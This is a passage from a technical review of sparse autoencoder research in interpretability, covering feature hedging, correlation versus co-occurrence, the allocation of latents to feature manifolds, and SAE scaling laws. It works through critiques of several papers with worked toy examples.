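The first inequality follows from the equation for D + R. The second restates the premise that no monosemantic SAE reaches the required error within r. The theorem therefore measures the size of any tax, but does not show when there is one.

Mencattini and colleagues add that the tax grows as more inputs contain large groups of concepts, because this raises the average number present. However, that average is the sum of the individual concepts' frequencies and does not depend on which concepts occur together. In the two-concept example, when the share of inputs containing both concepts rises from 1% to 5%, the average stays at 0.20 while the rate of the polysemantic competitor falls from 0.19 to 0.15.

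### The synthetic sweep

To test the trade-off, Mencattini and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on artificial activations made from 20 concepts in 6 dimensions, with about 0.6 concepts present in an average input. They varied k from 1 to 8 and a penalty on mixing from 0 to 100, using seven random seeds. A stricter limit on polysemanticity went with a higher error at the same rate, or a higher rate at the same error. At a polysemanticity score of zero, the curve of rate against error was a staircase.

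These curves were almost bound to come out this way, because each one shows the best runs within some limit, and loosening the limit only adds runs to choose from. The theorem relies on the same nesting. A curve drawn through a finite number of runs with whole-number k will also tend to have steps. The sweep is informative mainly because it shows gaps between the curves, which means that in this setting monosemanticity worsened the tradeoff between rate and distortion after training.

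The setting also departs from the model because twenty concepts cannot all be perpendicular in six dimensions, and some of the mixing may come from their overlap. With 0.6 concepts present on average, even k = 1 is enough for many inputs. Mencattini and colleagues also cite the sweep as evidence that the cost grows with co-occurrence, but the settings they list vary k, the penalty and the seed, not how often concepts occur together.

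### Three concepts and two latents

The smallest useful case has three concepts, i, j and k, and an SAE with two latents. Since k now names a concept, K denotes the number of latents that may be active at once. Under the model's assumptions, the squared error on an input is the number of concepts the SAE misses plus the number it wrongly adds, so the average error depends only on how often each combination of concepts occurs.

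Suppose first that K = 2, so both latents may fire. In the following example, 75% of inputs contain none of the three concepts. The best monosemantic SAE represents j and k and never reconstructs i. The alternative is a hedged SAE, in which one latent outputs i + j when both concepts are present and the other represents k.

| Concepts present | Probability | Error with latents j and k | Error with latents i + j and k |
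|---|---|---|---|
| i and j | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| j only | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |
| j and k | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| k only | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average error | | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The hedged SAE has less than a third of the error and a lower rate, with 0.23 active latents per input instead of 0.26. A monosemantic SAE of this width cannot match this error, whatever its rate, because leaving out even the rarest concept adds 0.10 to the error.

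With p_ij for the probability that i and j are present without k, and similar symbols for the other combinations, Mencattini and colleagues give the condition under which this hedged code wins:

p_ij + p_ijk > p_j + p_jk

The left side is the probability that i and j occur together, and the right side is the probability that j occurs without i. The condition therefore holds when i is present on more than half of the inputs that contain j. In the example, i is present on 77% of them.

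Hedging can also combine the two concepts that already have latents. If j and k always occur together, on 10% of inputs, one latent for j + k reconstructs both, and the other latent can represent i. If i occurs alone on 5% of inputs, this lowers the error from 0.05 to zero.

Mencattini and colleagues also claim that feature splitting can lower the error of such a narrow SAE. In their split code, one latent writes i + j when both are present and the other writes i when it occurs without j. They give conditions under which this beats the monosemantic pair j and k at K = 2, on the premise that j and k form the best monosemantic pair. Those conditions can never hold. The split code misses k entirely and also misses j whenever j occurs without i, so its error is

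P(k) + P(j without i)

A monosemantic SAE with latents for i and j has an error of P(k), which is never higher than the split code's error. The best monosemantic pair does at least as well. The version of the split code that keeps a spare latent for j instead of i fails for the same reason. If both latents may fire, separate latents for i and j can reconstruct every combination that the split latents can. Splitting still lowers L0, but this does not help a TopK SAE that has room for both latents.

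The claim does hold at K = 1. Suppose i and j occur together on 10% of inputs, i alone on 5%, j alone on 1% and k alone on 2%. The split code misses only the inputs with j or k alone, for an error of 0.03. The best monosemantic SAE has latents for i and k, so it misses j both when j occurs with i and when j occurs alone, for an error of 0.11. A hedged SAE with latents for i + j and k has an error of 0.06. Splitting can therefore reduce error in a narrow SAE, but in this three-concept model it does so only when the limit on active latents prevents the SAE from representing i and j separately.

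### Co-occurrence or correlation?

Two concepts can often occur together without being correlated, because both are common. Mencattini and colleagues argue that mixing depends on co-occurrence rather than correlation, because their conditions use the raw probabilities of combinations without comparing them to chance. *Feature Hedging* had attributed mixing to correlation, based on experiments on an SAE with a single latent.

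In those experiments, *Feature Hedging* used two concepts, i and j, with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions, and varied how likely i was when j was present and when j was absent. The latent mainly learned j. When the concepts were independent, it learned j alone, even though both were present on 5% of inputs. The decoder bias, a fixed vector added to every reconstruction, learned i with a strength of 0.2, the probability of i.

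The bias explains most of the disagreement. Suppose the latent has the value 1 when j is present and 0 otherwise. The decoder must then predict i from this value, and minimising the squared error is a simple regression. Without j, the reconstruction contains only the bias, so the bias should contain i with strength P(i | not j). The latent's atom adds the difference:

strength of i in the atom = P(i | j) − P(i | not j)

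This difference has the same sign as the correlation and is zero when the concepts are independent. If the bias has to be zero, as in the model of Mencattini and colleagues, the atom has to predict i on its own, and the best strength for i in the atom is P(i | j). The atom should then contain some of i if the two concepts ever occur together, even when they are negatively correlated.

| Relation between i and j | P(i given j) | P(i given not j) | Predicted strength of i, with bias | Predicted strength of i, no bias | Trained latent |
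|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | j only |
| i occurs only with j | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | j plus some i |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | j plus some i, if the L1 penalty is weak |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | j minus some i |

The trained SAEs had a bias, and their latents match the predictions for that case, though only approximately in size. When i occurred only with j, i's share was about a quarter of j's rather than the predicted fifth, because the encoder also changes during training.

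The same calculation explains the threshold of one half in the three-concept case, where an atom had to contain either all of i or none of it. Without a bias, the ideal strength is P(i | j), which rounds to 1 exactly when it is above one half.

Mencattini and colleagues refer to a counterexample in their appendix, with hedging at zero correlation and no hedging at strong correlation, but the appendix does not contain one. Both cases are easy to construct. For the first, suppose three independent concepts are each present on 60% of inputs. The best monosemantic SAE with two latents has an error of 0.60, and the hedged one has an error of 0.48. But a bias containing i with strength 0.6 would reduce the monosemantic SAE's error to 0.24, and hedging would lose its advantage. For the second, suppose i and j are each present on 10% of inputs and together on 4.5%. Their correlation is 0.39, but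 P(i | j) is 0.45, so the model predicts no hedging through this mechanism. An SAE with unrestricted weights and a bias would still include i in the atom for j, with a strength of about 0.39.

Co-occurrence is therefore the right criterion for an SAE without biases. Ordinary SAEs have a trained decoder bias, so correlation is the better criterion for them. The distinction matters less for rare concepts. If i is present on 5% of inputs and on more than half of the inputs with j, the two occur together more than ten times as often as chance would predict, so they are also strongly correlated.

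### Why a little mixing lowers the error

*Feature Hedging* traces the mixing to squared error with a case that can be solved by hand. A parent concept is present alone on 30% of inputs and with its child on another 10%, and the child never occurs alone. The SAE has one latent, with the same direction for encoding and decoding. If the direction matches the parent exactly, the SAE misses the child every time it appears, and the average error is 0.10. Tilting the direction towards the child by an angle φ gives an error of

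0.3 sin²φ + 0.1(1 − sin 2φ)

Tilting by a small angle φ adds about 0.3φ² to the error from inputs with the parent alone and subtracts about 0.2φ from the error from inputs with both. Halving the angle quarters the increase but only halves the reduction, so a small enough tilt always reduces the overall error. The error is lowest, at 0.070, when the angle is about 17 degrees.

A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent this. The child never occurs without the parent, so adding some of the child to the encoder doesn't make the latent fire more often. Adding a negative component doesn't either, so the penalty also fails for negatively correlated concepts. The penalty can help with positively correlated concepts if i sometimes occurs without j, because a latent that includes i may then fire on i alone. In the experiment, these concepts stayed mixed at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but separated at 0.1.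 Adding a second latent separated both the positively and the negatively correlated concepts, even at the weaker penalty.

An SAE with a latent for every concept can still mix concepts if too few latents may be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) trained an SAE with five latents on five perpendicular concepts, each present on 40% of inputs, so that an average of two were present at a time. The first concept was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. With an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five concepts. With an L0 of 1.8, training started from the correct solution and moved away from it. The latents for the other four concepts each took on some of the first concept, but none of one another. Any two of those four still occurred together on 16% of inputs, which is further evidence that mixing in SAEs with a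 bias depends on correlation rather than co-occurrence. When the correlation was made negative, the added components became negative too.

With 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is below the true number of concepts present, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, because some small change towards mixed atoms reduces it. Comparing SAEs by their error at equal L0 would therefore rank a mixed SAE above the correct one.

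Starting training with too low an L0 can have lasting effects. When the L0 started at 2 and gradually rose to the correct value of 11, many latents stayed mixed. When it started at 20 and came down to 11, the latents learned the correct concepts. Keeping the L0 too high also produced some mixed latents, although many others were still correct, while keeping it too low affected every latent.

### What the assumptions exclude

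Mencattini and colleagues say their assumptions are meant to isolate the effect of co-occurrence, and they do not expect the formulas to hold exactly in real SAEs. The most restrictive assumption is that concepts are perpendicular. A d-dimensional space can hold at most d perpendicular concepts, so an SAE with fewer latents than concepts would also have fewer latents than dimensions, whereas the GPT-2 SAE has far more latents than dimensions. Superposition also requires concepts whose directions overlap, which this assumption rules out.

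The equation for D + R also fails when concept directions overlap. If two concepts have a cosine of 0.1 and both are present, subtracting one of them reduces the squared error by 1.2 units instead of 1. D + R is then no longer fixed for a monosemantic SAE, and the simple formula for the rate tax no longer holds.

When concepts vary in strength, a latent for i + j reconstructs both perfectly only if their strengths have a fixed ratio. Otherwise some error remains, so the on-off model overstates the benefit of mixing. The restriction to whole concepts has the opposite effect on the model's estimate, because it rules out the slight mixing that lowers the error in the experiments.

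Zero biases also prevent the latent for i + j from firing only when both concepts are present, because that requires a threshold, which an encoder without a bias doesn't have. In the three-concept example, an encoder that responds only to j would give the same error of 0.03, but the latent would also fire when j occurs without i. This would raise the rate from 0.23 to 0.26, the same as for the monosemantic SAE.

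The general theorem holds without any of these assumptions, but it doesn't establish the size of the penalty or the role of co-occurrence. The claim that mixing can lower the error has broader support, since the SAEs in *Feature Hedging* and those of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had biases and unrestricted weights.

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing polysemanticity without raising rate or distortion requires different training data, not just a better architecture or optimiser. Within their model, this is correct for an SAE that already gets below the monosemantic total. In the example, the hedged SAE's rate and error add up to 0.26, while those of any monosemantic SAE add up to 0.36, whatever its width. But this measures rate as L0, and measuring it in bits can rank the same codes differently. The conclusion also doesn't rule out accepting a higher rate. A third latent would reconstruct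 the example perfectly with 0.36 active latents per input, and many researchers would accept that increase to get latents they could interpret.

### Measuring hedging in a language model

No one has a list of the true concepts in a language model, so *Feature Hedging* measures mixing indirectly. If an old latent contains part of a concept that has no latent of its own, adding a latent for that concept should remove that part from the old one. *Feature Hedging* adds 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continues training both this SAE and a copy without the new latents on the same text. The hedging degree is the average difference between the old atoms in the two SAEs, measured along the new atoms, minus the same quantity along 64 random directions.

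On Google's Gemma-2-2b, the hedging degree fell as SAE width grew from 128 to 65,536 but never reached zero. It was much higher at widths of 4,096 and below than in wider SAEs. L0 had a smaller effect, with somewhat more hedging in BatchTopK SAEs when L0 was very low.

The fall in hedging degree with width fits the theory, but the size of the hedging degree is harder to interpret. Trained atoms tend to point in directions where activations vary a lot, and any further training is likely to move the old atoms in such directions too. Random directions are a weak baseline for this movement, so some of the remaining hedging degree could reflect ordinary readjustment.

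A single added latent in an SAE with 8,192 latents gave a clearer example. It responded to references to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link such files. The old latent looks like a parent concept that had included part of its child.

Widening an SAE reduces hedging but makes it more prone to absorption, so width does not fully prevent mixed latents. In the encoder, hedging adds some of the child concept to the parent's latent, while absorption subtracts it. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents to each reconstruct the activation on their own, reduce absorption, but their small inner groups behave like narrow SAEs and show more hedging.

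*Feature Hedging* proposes weighting the groups' losses so that the two effects cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, they canceled almost perfectly when the inner group had a weight of 0.25. When the children were present on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single weight made the effects cancel for all three. At the best compromise, the parent's latent still included some of the most common child and subtracted some of the rarest.

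## How latents are shared out as dictionaries grow

Widening an SAE fixes hedging only if the new latents go to concepts that have none. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) study when this happens in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. Feature manifolds are concepts that vary continuously over a curve or surface, such as hue or the day of the week. An SAE can cover such a concept with more and more latents, each responding to a narrower range. If adding another latent to the manifold lowers the training loss more than adding a first latent for some rare concept would, the rare concept gets none. They adapt their model from Brill's (2024) *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, which describes how a neural network divides its capacity among patterns in its training data.

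### A budget of latents

Suppose each activation is a sum of contributions from the concepts present. Concept i is present on a share pᵢ of inputs and has its own subspace, which may have several dimensions. Michaud and colleagues assume that each latent fires only when one particular concept is present, that its atom lies in that concept's subspace, and that the subspaces are perpendicular. By Pythagoras, the squared errors for the concepts then add up, and so do the L0 or L1 penalties. The average loss becomes

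loss = Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = m

where nᵢ is the number of latents for concept i. Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the lowest average loss, error plus penalty, that this many latents can reach on inputs containing only that concept.

These assumptions exclude hedging and absorption, since both involve latents that depend on more than one concept. Requiring the subspaces to be perpendicular also limits the number of concepts to d, while the model is meant for millions. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real concepts overlap and that absorption occurs, but accept the simplification to study the competition for latents by itself.

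The simplest case has only discrete concepts, each either absent or present with strength 1. Such a concept has a loss of 1 without a latent and about λ with one, and further latents change nothing. A first latent for concept i therefore gains pᵢ(1 − λ), so the best SAE gives one latent to each of the m most frequent concepts. If the frequencies follow a power law, pᵢ ∝ i^(−(1+α)), the concepts left out have a combined frequency proportional to

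(m+1)^(−(1+α)) + (m+2)^(−(1+α)) + … ≈ m^(−α)/α

The loss therefore falls as m^(−α) towards a floor set by the sparsity penalty. With α = 0.5, the hundredth concept is a thousand times rarer than the first, and quadrupling the width halves the part of the loss above the floor.

### Equal marginal gains

For manifolds, Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss for each concept falls gradually, as n^(−β), with the same β for all concepts. One more latent for concept i then reduces the total loss by about

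β pᵢ nᵢ^(−(1+β))

In the best allocation, this gain is the same for every concept that has latents. Otherwise, moving a latent from a concept with a smaller gain to one with a larger gain would lower the loss. Setting the gains equal gives

nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−γ), with γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

Let C be the number of concepts found, meaning the rank at which the allocation drops to one latent. Then nᵢ = (C/i)^γ, and adding up the latents gives

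m = C^γ (1 + 2^(−γ) + 3^(−γ) + … + C^(−γ))

If α < β, then γ is below 1 and the sum in brackets grows like C^(1−γ)/(1−γ). The powers of C combine to give C ≈ (1−γ)m, so the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the width. The loss falls as m^(−α), as it did for discrete concepts.

If β < α, γ is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant however many concepts it includes. Most latents then belong to the few most common concepts, and

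C ∝ m^(1/γ) = m^((1+β)/(1+α))

The loss falls as m^(−β), and the share of latents that represent new concepts shrinks towards zero. The table applies these formulas to an SAE with a million latents and α = 0.5.

| β | Latents for the most common concept | Concepts found | Eventual growth in concepts for ten times the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,500 | 260,000 | 10 times |
| 0.25 | 202,000 | 26,000 | 6.8 times |
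| 0.05 | 346,000 | 7,500 | 5 times |

Even in the first row, which is in the favourable regime, the SAE finds only about one concept for every four latents.

Brill tested the allocation rule on simulated data, with a nearest-neighbour predictor that divided its stored examples among clusters of different sizes. Out of 2,000 random ways to share 500 units of capacity, the best was close to the predicted allocation. This supports the derivation, but it doesn't show that training an SAE by gradient descent produces the best allocation.

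### A single manifold can take most of the dictionary

In a numerical simulation, Michaud and colleagues dropped the assumption that all concepts are alike, making the most frequent concept a manifold and the others discrete, with α = 0.5. When β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only about 3 million concepts.

Equal marginal gains reproduce this figure. If n latents go to the manifold and C to discrete concepts, the best split satisfies

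β n^(−(1+β)) = C^(−1.5), with n + C = 100 million

For β = 0.05, the manifold gets 97 million latents and everything else gets 2.9 million. For β = 1, the manifold gets about 1 million. The simulation optimised this formula rather than training an SAE, so its result depends on whether the loss for a real manifold keeps falling as a power law through tens of millions of latents.

### Tiling a circle

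Michaud and colleagues tested whether latents accumulate on a manifold by training ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle of radius 1. Each latent fired on one arc, and the arcs got shorter as the number of latents grew, a pattern they call tiling. The loss kept falling slightly until the circle had dozens of latents.

The gain comes mainly from the penalty. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can already reconstruct every point on the circle exactly. But a point at angle θ then needs latents with values |cos θ| and |sin θ|, which add up to 1.27 on average, while a latent pointing straight at it needs a value of only 1. With n evenly spaced atoms, and the two nearest sharing each point, the average L1 norm is

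tan(π/n) / (π/n) ≈ 1 + π²/(3n²)

That is 1.05 for eight latents and 1.006 for 24. Tiling can therefore reduce the penalty by at most about a fifth, and eight latents achieve most of that reduction.

The blocks of atoms that Fel and colleagues use would remove this incentive. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) explains that their rule for choosing active blocks depends only on the length of the vector inside each block. A whole colour circle can then activate as one unit, which should in theory reduce tiling.

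### Code points on a manifold

High-resolution quantisation, the part of coding theory that deals with large codebooks, gives an estimate of β. *Quadratic optimal functional quantization of stochastic processes and numerical applications* (2007) describes a simple codebook for points spread evenly over a cube with q dimensions and sides of length 1. It divides the cube into n equal smaller cubes and uses their midpoints as code points. Each small cube has sides of length n^(−1/q), and the squared error in each coordinate averages one twelfth of the side squared. The total is

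(q/12) × n^(−2/q)

Zador's theorem shows that n code points in q dimensions leave a squared error of order n^(−2/q) at best. Rearranging the points can reduce the constant but cannot improve the exponent. *Asymptotic quantization on Riemannian manifolds via covering growth estimates* (2024) explains that the theorem extends to curved manifolds of dimension q. For the circle, where q = 1, the error is about π²/(3n²), the same as the excess L1 norm of n atoms.

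Brill's model has a matching exponent of 2/q when the approximation is constant within each cell, and 4/q when it is linear. On a smooth manifold, points in a cell of radius r lie up to about r from its centre but only about r² from the tangent plane, so the squared errors are of order r² and r⁴. Because r shrinks as n^(−1/q), these errors fall as n^(−2/q) and n^(−4/q). An SAE with several latents active at once can reconstruct points on the tangent plane, so its error may fall at the faster rate.

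These exponents suggest which manifolds could dominate a dictionary. If β = 2/q, the condition β < α becomes q > 2/α. With α = 0.5, a manifold would need more than four dimensions to dominate, or more than eight if β = 4/q, so circles and lines would not qualify. However, the formulas hold only for large n. *Provably Near-Optimal PQ in the Extended Zador Model* (2026) finds that a codebook of limited size effectively does not encode directions in which the data vary little. A long, thin surface would therefore behave like a curve until the dictionary became much larger.

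Classical bit allocation, including reverse water-filling, also equalises marginal gains, but its budget is the number of bits sent. To identify one of n code points on concept i's manifold, the sender uses log₂ nᵢ bits, and does so on a share pᵢ of inputs. The best allocation then satisfies

β pᵢ nᵢ^(−(1+β)) = μ pᵢ/nᵢ

where μ is the price of a unit of rate. The frequency pᵢ cancels, so every manifold gets the same number of code points and has the same error. More points for a common concept reduce the error on more inputs, but they also lengthen the message on just as many. Shannon's theory does not charge for the size of the codebook. In the allocation model, rare concepts lose out to common manifolds because the width is limited.

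### Spheres with fixed and varying radius

Michaud and colleagues repeated the circle experiment on the surfaces of higher-dimensional spheres. For the spheres with more dimensions, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. For dimensions six to eight, the slope between 100 and 10,000 latents corresponded to β of roughly 0.05, so a hundred times as many latents reduced the loss by about 21%.

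That slope is much shallower than 2/q, which would be 0.25 or more. One reason is that the measured loss includes a penalty that tiling cannot remove. With the experiments' λ = 0.1, even a latent pointing straight at a point of length 1 leaves a loss of 0.0975. A true power law with β = 0.05 would eventually fall below that loss. The measured slope may describe the marginal gains up to 10,000 latents, but extending it to the 97 million in the simulation isn't justified.

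When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead levelled off early, at about two latents for each dimension of the surrounding space. The SAEs had probably learned a basis, with one latent for the positive and one for the negative direction of each axis. This happened with both ReLU SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs, whose latents output zero below a learned threshold. Michaud and colleagues consider this arguably their most important observation, because concepts in real networks vary in intensity. If real manifolds also vary this way, they may not leave fewer latents for rare concepts.

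A likely explanation is that these encoders rely on fixed thresholds to tile. Suppose a latent should fire only within 15 degrees of its direction. For points at radius 1, this requires a threshold of cos 15° ≈ 0.97. With that threshold, the latent never fires on points at radius 0.9, and at radius 2 it fires on everything within 61 degrees. A TopK encoder without biases ranks the latents instead, and the ranking does not change when a point moves directly away from the centre. The early levelling off might therefore not occur in TopK SAEs, which these experiments did not include.

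### Tiling and splitting

Tiling and feature splitting both use several narrow latents in place of a broad one, but they help for different reasons. In feature splitting, a latent for "P" words in physics depends on two concepts, the letter and the subject, and lowers L0 only because they occur together. The allocation model excludes such latents by assumption, so in that model a second latent for a discrete concept has no benefit. Tiling can lower the loss even for a concept that never occurs with any other, because each tile covers a different part of the same manifold.

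Splitting two yes-or-no concepts ends with three latents. Splitting a manifold has no such limit, but each additional tile brings a smaller gain than the last. The tiles are also ordered, with neighbouring latents firing one after another as the concept's value changes and overlapping at the borders.

Bricken and colleagues found more base64 latents in larger dictionaries, which could reflect either a fixed set of discrete features or a manifold. If the features are discrete, the number of latents should stop growing once each feature has one, whereas if they form a manifold, it could keep growing.

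### Which regime real SAEs are in

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open because they know neither the frequencies of the true concepts nor the shapes of the manifolds. To estimate α roughly, they ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, frequency fell with a slope of −0.74 in the SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 in the one with 32,000. They conclude that α could be about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matched one concept. But the model defines the slope as −(1+α), so these slopes give α values of −0.26 and −0.43. α cannot stay negative over an infinite list of concepts, because their frequencies would sum to infinity, so the curve would have to steepen among rarer concepts.

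Tiling would also make the latents' frequencies more similar. If one tile fires at a time and all the tiles of a concept fire equally often, each fires on pᵢ/nᵢ of inputs, which is proportional to nᵢ^β under the best allocation. For β = 0.05 and a dictionary of this size, all latent frequencies would be within a factor of two of each other. The measured frequencies fell by a factor of 14 to 30. This is evidence against every concept being a manifold with β = 0.05, but there could still be a few large manifolds among many discrete concepts.

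Michaud and colleagues offer another estimate of α, which they call highly speculative. If concepts correspond to the separate abilities that a language model gains as it grows, α should equal the scaling exponent of the language model's own loss with model size. Published values for this exponent include 0.07 and 0.34.

They also looked for tiling in the atoms' directions, since many latents on a low-dimensional manifold should have close neighbours. In Gemma Scope SAEs, few atoms had a cosine very close to 1 with their nearest neighbour. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined, the neighbours of these latents did not fire once in over 250 million tokens. Many of the latents that did fire responded to single digits or letters. In SAEs trained on InceptionV1, a larger share of atoms had very close neighbours, though these could be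 duplicates.

A lack of close neighbours is weak evidence against tiling in higher dimensions. Even among 10,000 random directions in eight dimensions, the nearest neighbour typically has a cosine of only about 0.94. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, also found that the similarity of atoms did not show which latents belonged to the same manifold, and that how the latents fired together was a better guide.

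Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on Llama-3.1-8B and studied concepts that the model represents as manifolds, such as temperatures, colours and years. Moving activations along these manifolds changed the model's answers smoothly, which suggests that the model uses them. When the researchers reconstructed each manifold by adding latents one at a time, the reconstruction kept improving well after the latents outnumbered the dimensions containing the manifold. Many latents responded to limited, overlapping ranges of values, although some followed other patterns, such as the last digit of a year. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) also found families of latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku that divide up a curved manifold representing the number of characters in a line of text.

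Real SAEs do not always learn the compact basis that Michaud and colleagues found when the radius varied. Bhalla and colleagues describe the usual outcome as dilution, in which many partly redundant latents together represent a manifold. This is evidence that common manifolds get extra latents, but not that those latents crowd out rare concepts.

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested how a manifold's shape affects how much widening an SAE reduces its error. They trained TopK SAEs with 256 to 4,096 latents on 150 artificial manifolds, varying dimension and curvature independently. Among manifolds with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with width, and curvature alone explained 9%. Curvature better predicted the error remaining at the largest width. The importance of dimension fits the quantisation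 formula, although the formula assumes one latent per point and these SAEs combined 32.

The same study links geometry to the scaling of SAEs in Gemma 2's layers, but the regime can't be determined from a scaling exponent alone. In the allocation model, the loss falls as m^(−α) or m^(−β), whichever is slower, so a measured slope could reflect either exponent. To tell the regimes apart, researchers would need to count the distinct concepts that SAEs find at several widths, and no published study appears to have done this for a language model.

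## What trained sparse autoencoders show

In experiments from 2024, Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many widths on GPT-4's activations until the error stopped falling. With L for the share of the variance left unexplained, they fitted the formula

L(m, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln m − 0.042 ln k ln m) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term is a power law in the width m, and it gets steeper as the number of active latents k grows. At k = 32 the exponent is −0.16, so doubling the width removes about 11% of this term. At k = 512 the exponent is −0.28, and doubling the width removes about 18%. Widening does not lower the second term, which is 20% of the variance at k = 32 and 16% at k = 512. The formula holds only while k is far below d, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches d.

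The floor cannot be a true limit, since an endlessly wide SAE could reconstruct every activation with a single latent. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain some unstructured noise, whose error would fall so slowly with width that it looks constant. The bound for white noise fits this suggestion. It falls with width roughly as m^(−2k/(d−k)), so for k = 32 and, say, d = 4,000, doubling the width lowers it by only about 1%. (The true d for GPT-4 is not public.)

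The dependence on k is also relevant to the allocation model, in which α or β sets the slope. α depends only on how common the concepts are, so if α alone set the slope, changing k should not affect the slope.

### Fewer latents and fewer bits

Gao and colleagues warn that comparing errors across widths is unfair, because a wider SAE with the same k has a looser information bottleneck. Counting bits corrects for this. The table compares three SAEs that, by their formula, each leave 43% of the variance unexplained. The bits are counted as for GPT-2, with the active latents sent as a set and 7 bits for each value.

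| Active latents k | Width needed | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 15,500 | 1,961 |
| 64 | 32,800 | 1,112 |
| 32 | 93,400 | 635 |

The widest and sparsest SAE has the shortest code. Widening the SAE adds a bit or two to each label but saves about 15 bits or more for every latent it makes unnecessary. Ayonrinde and colleagues found the shortest description at an intermediate L0 on MNIST, but no such minimum appears here.

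Including the bits needed to describe the decoder changes the comparison little. Going from the second row to the third saves 477 bits per token and adds about 60,600 atoms. Even if each atom had 10,000 weights of 8 bits, the saving would exceed the extra decoder bits after about 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion. Minimizing description length therefore gives little reason to stop widening SAEs in this range, at least if all latents are treated as equally likely to fire. Summing the entropy of each latent separately could give a different result, but that requires every latent's firing rate.

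An SAE can also have a low squared error and still greatly affect the language model. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their SAE with 16 million latents, the model's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a common measure that compares this increase in loss with the increase from setting the activations to zero, because zeroing them raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

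### Do the curves of different SAEs cross?

If the rate-distortion curves of two SAEs cross, one is better for coarse descriptions and the other for fine ones, so their ranking depends on the rate. When a reader raised this possibility online, Ayonrinde and colleagues replied that they expected crossings at a constant bit rate but had not tested this rigorously. They also suspected that letting the bit rate vary within a single SAE might avoid the problem.

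Under the formula from Gao and colleagues, the rate-distortion curves for SAEs of different widths do not cross. At errors between 35% and 50% of the variance, the wider SAE needs fewer active latents and fewer bits. But each point on these curves is a separately trained SAE, so the curves don't show how a single SAE performs at different rates.

In the toy model of 50 concepts in *Sparse but Wrong*, the curves of error against number of active latents for two fixed dictionaries probably cross somewhere between 5 and 11 latents. With 5, the mixed dictionary that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained had a lower error than the correct one. With 11, the average number of concepts present, the correct dictionary leaves almost no error. The mixed dictionary would almost certainly still leave some, because it has to build each concept from several atoms and can't use negative latents to cancel the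 unwanted parts. Both dictionaries have 50 atoms, so the curves would also cross with the rate measured in bits if every value had the same precision.

The concepts in this toy model have no hierarchy, and the crossing comes from correlations that the mixed dictionary uses. A crossing therefore doesn't by itself show a hierarchy in which one SAE supplies the outline and another the detail.

### Lower error with worse latents

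In the toy model, a mixed dictionary does better than the correct one on the usual plot of error against L0 when L0 is low. Nobody has the correct dictionary for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs of the same mixing.

One sign of a wrong L0 is a higher average absolute cosine between pairs of atoms. Atoms become more alike when they take on parts of the same correlated concepts, and in the toy model this average was lowest at the correct L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200.

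They also tested the SAEs by sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to recognise a property of the text from only a few latents. Performance across more than 100 such tasks peaked at about the same L0. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse.

The agreement between the two measures is good evidence against a very low L0, but weaker evidence that 200 is the right value. In one Gemma layer, the average cosine stayed nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and the paper recommends using it to exclude bad values, not to find the best one. There may be no single best value. At an L0 of 750, some of Gemma's latents seemed to become cleaner while others fired too often, perhaps because each latent needs its own threshold. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each latent, held up better in probing at high L0 than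 BatchTopK SAEs, which use one threshold for all latents.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) allows a direct comparison on larger artificial data. It generates activations from 16,384 known concepts in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at a time. The concepts vary in frequency and strength, some are correlated, and 10,880 of them belong to trees in which a child appears only with its parent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs of five designs with 4,096 latents, at L0 values from 15 to 45. They measured how well atoms matched true directions, and used the F1 score to measure how well each latent's firing predicted the presence of its best-matching concept. The F1 score combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires.

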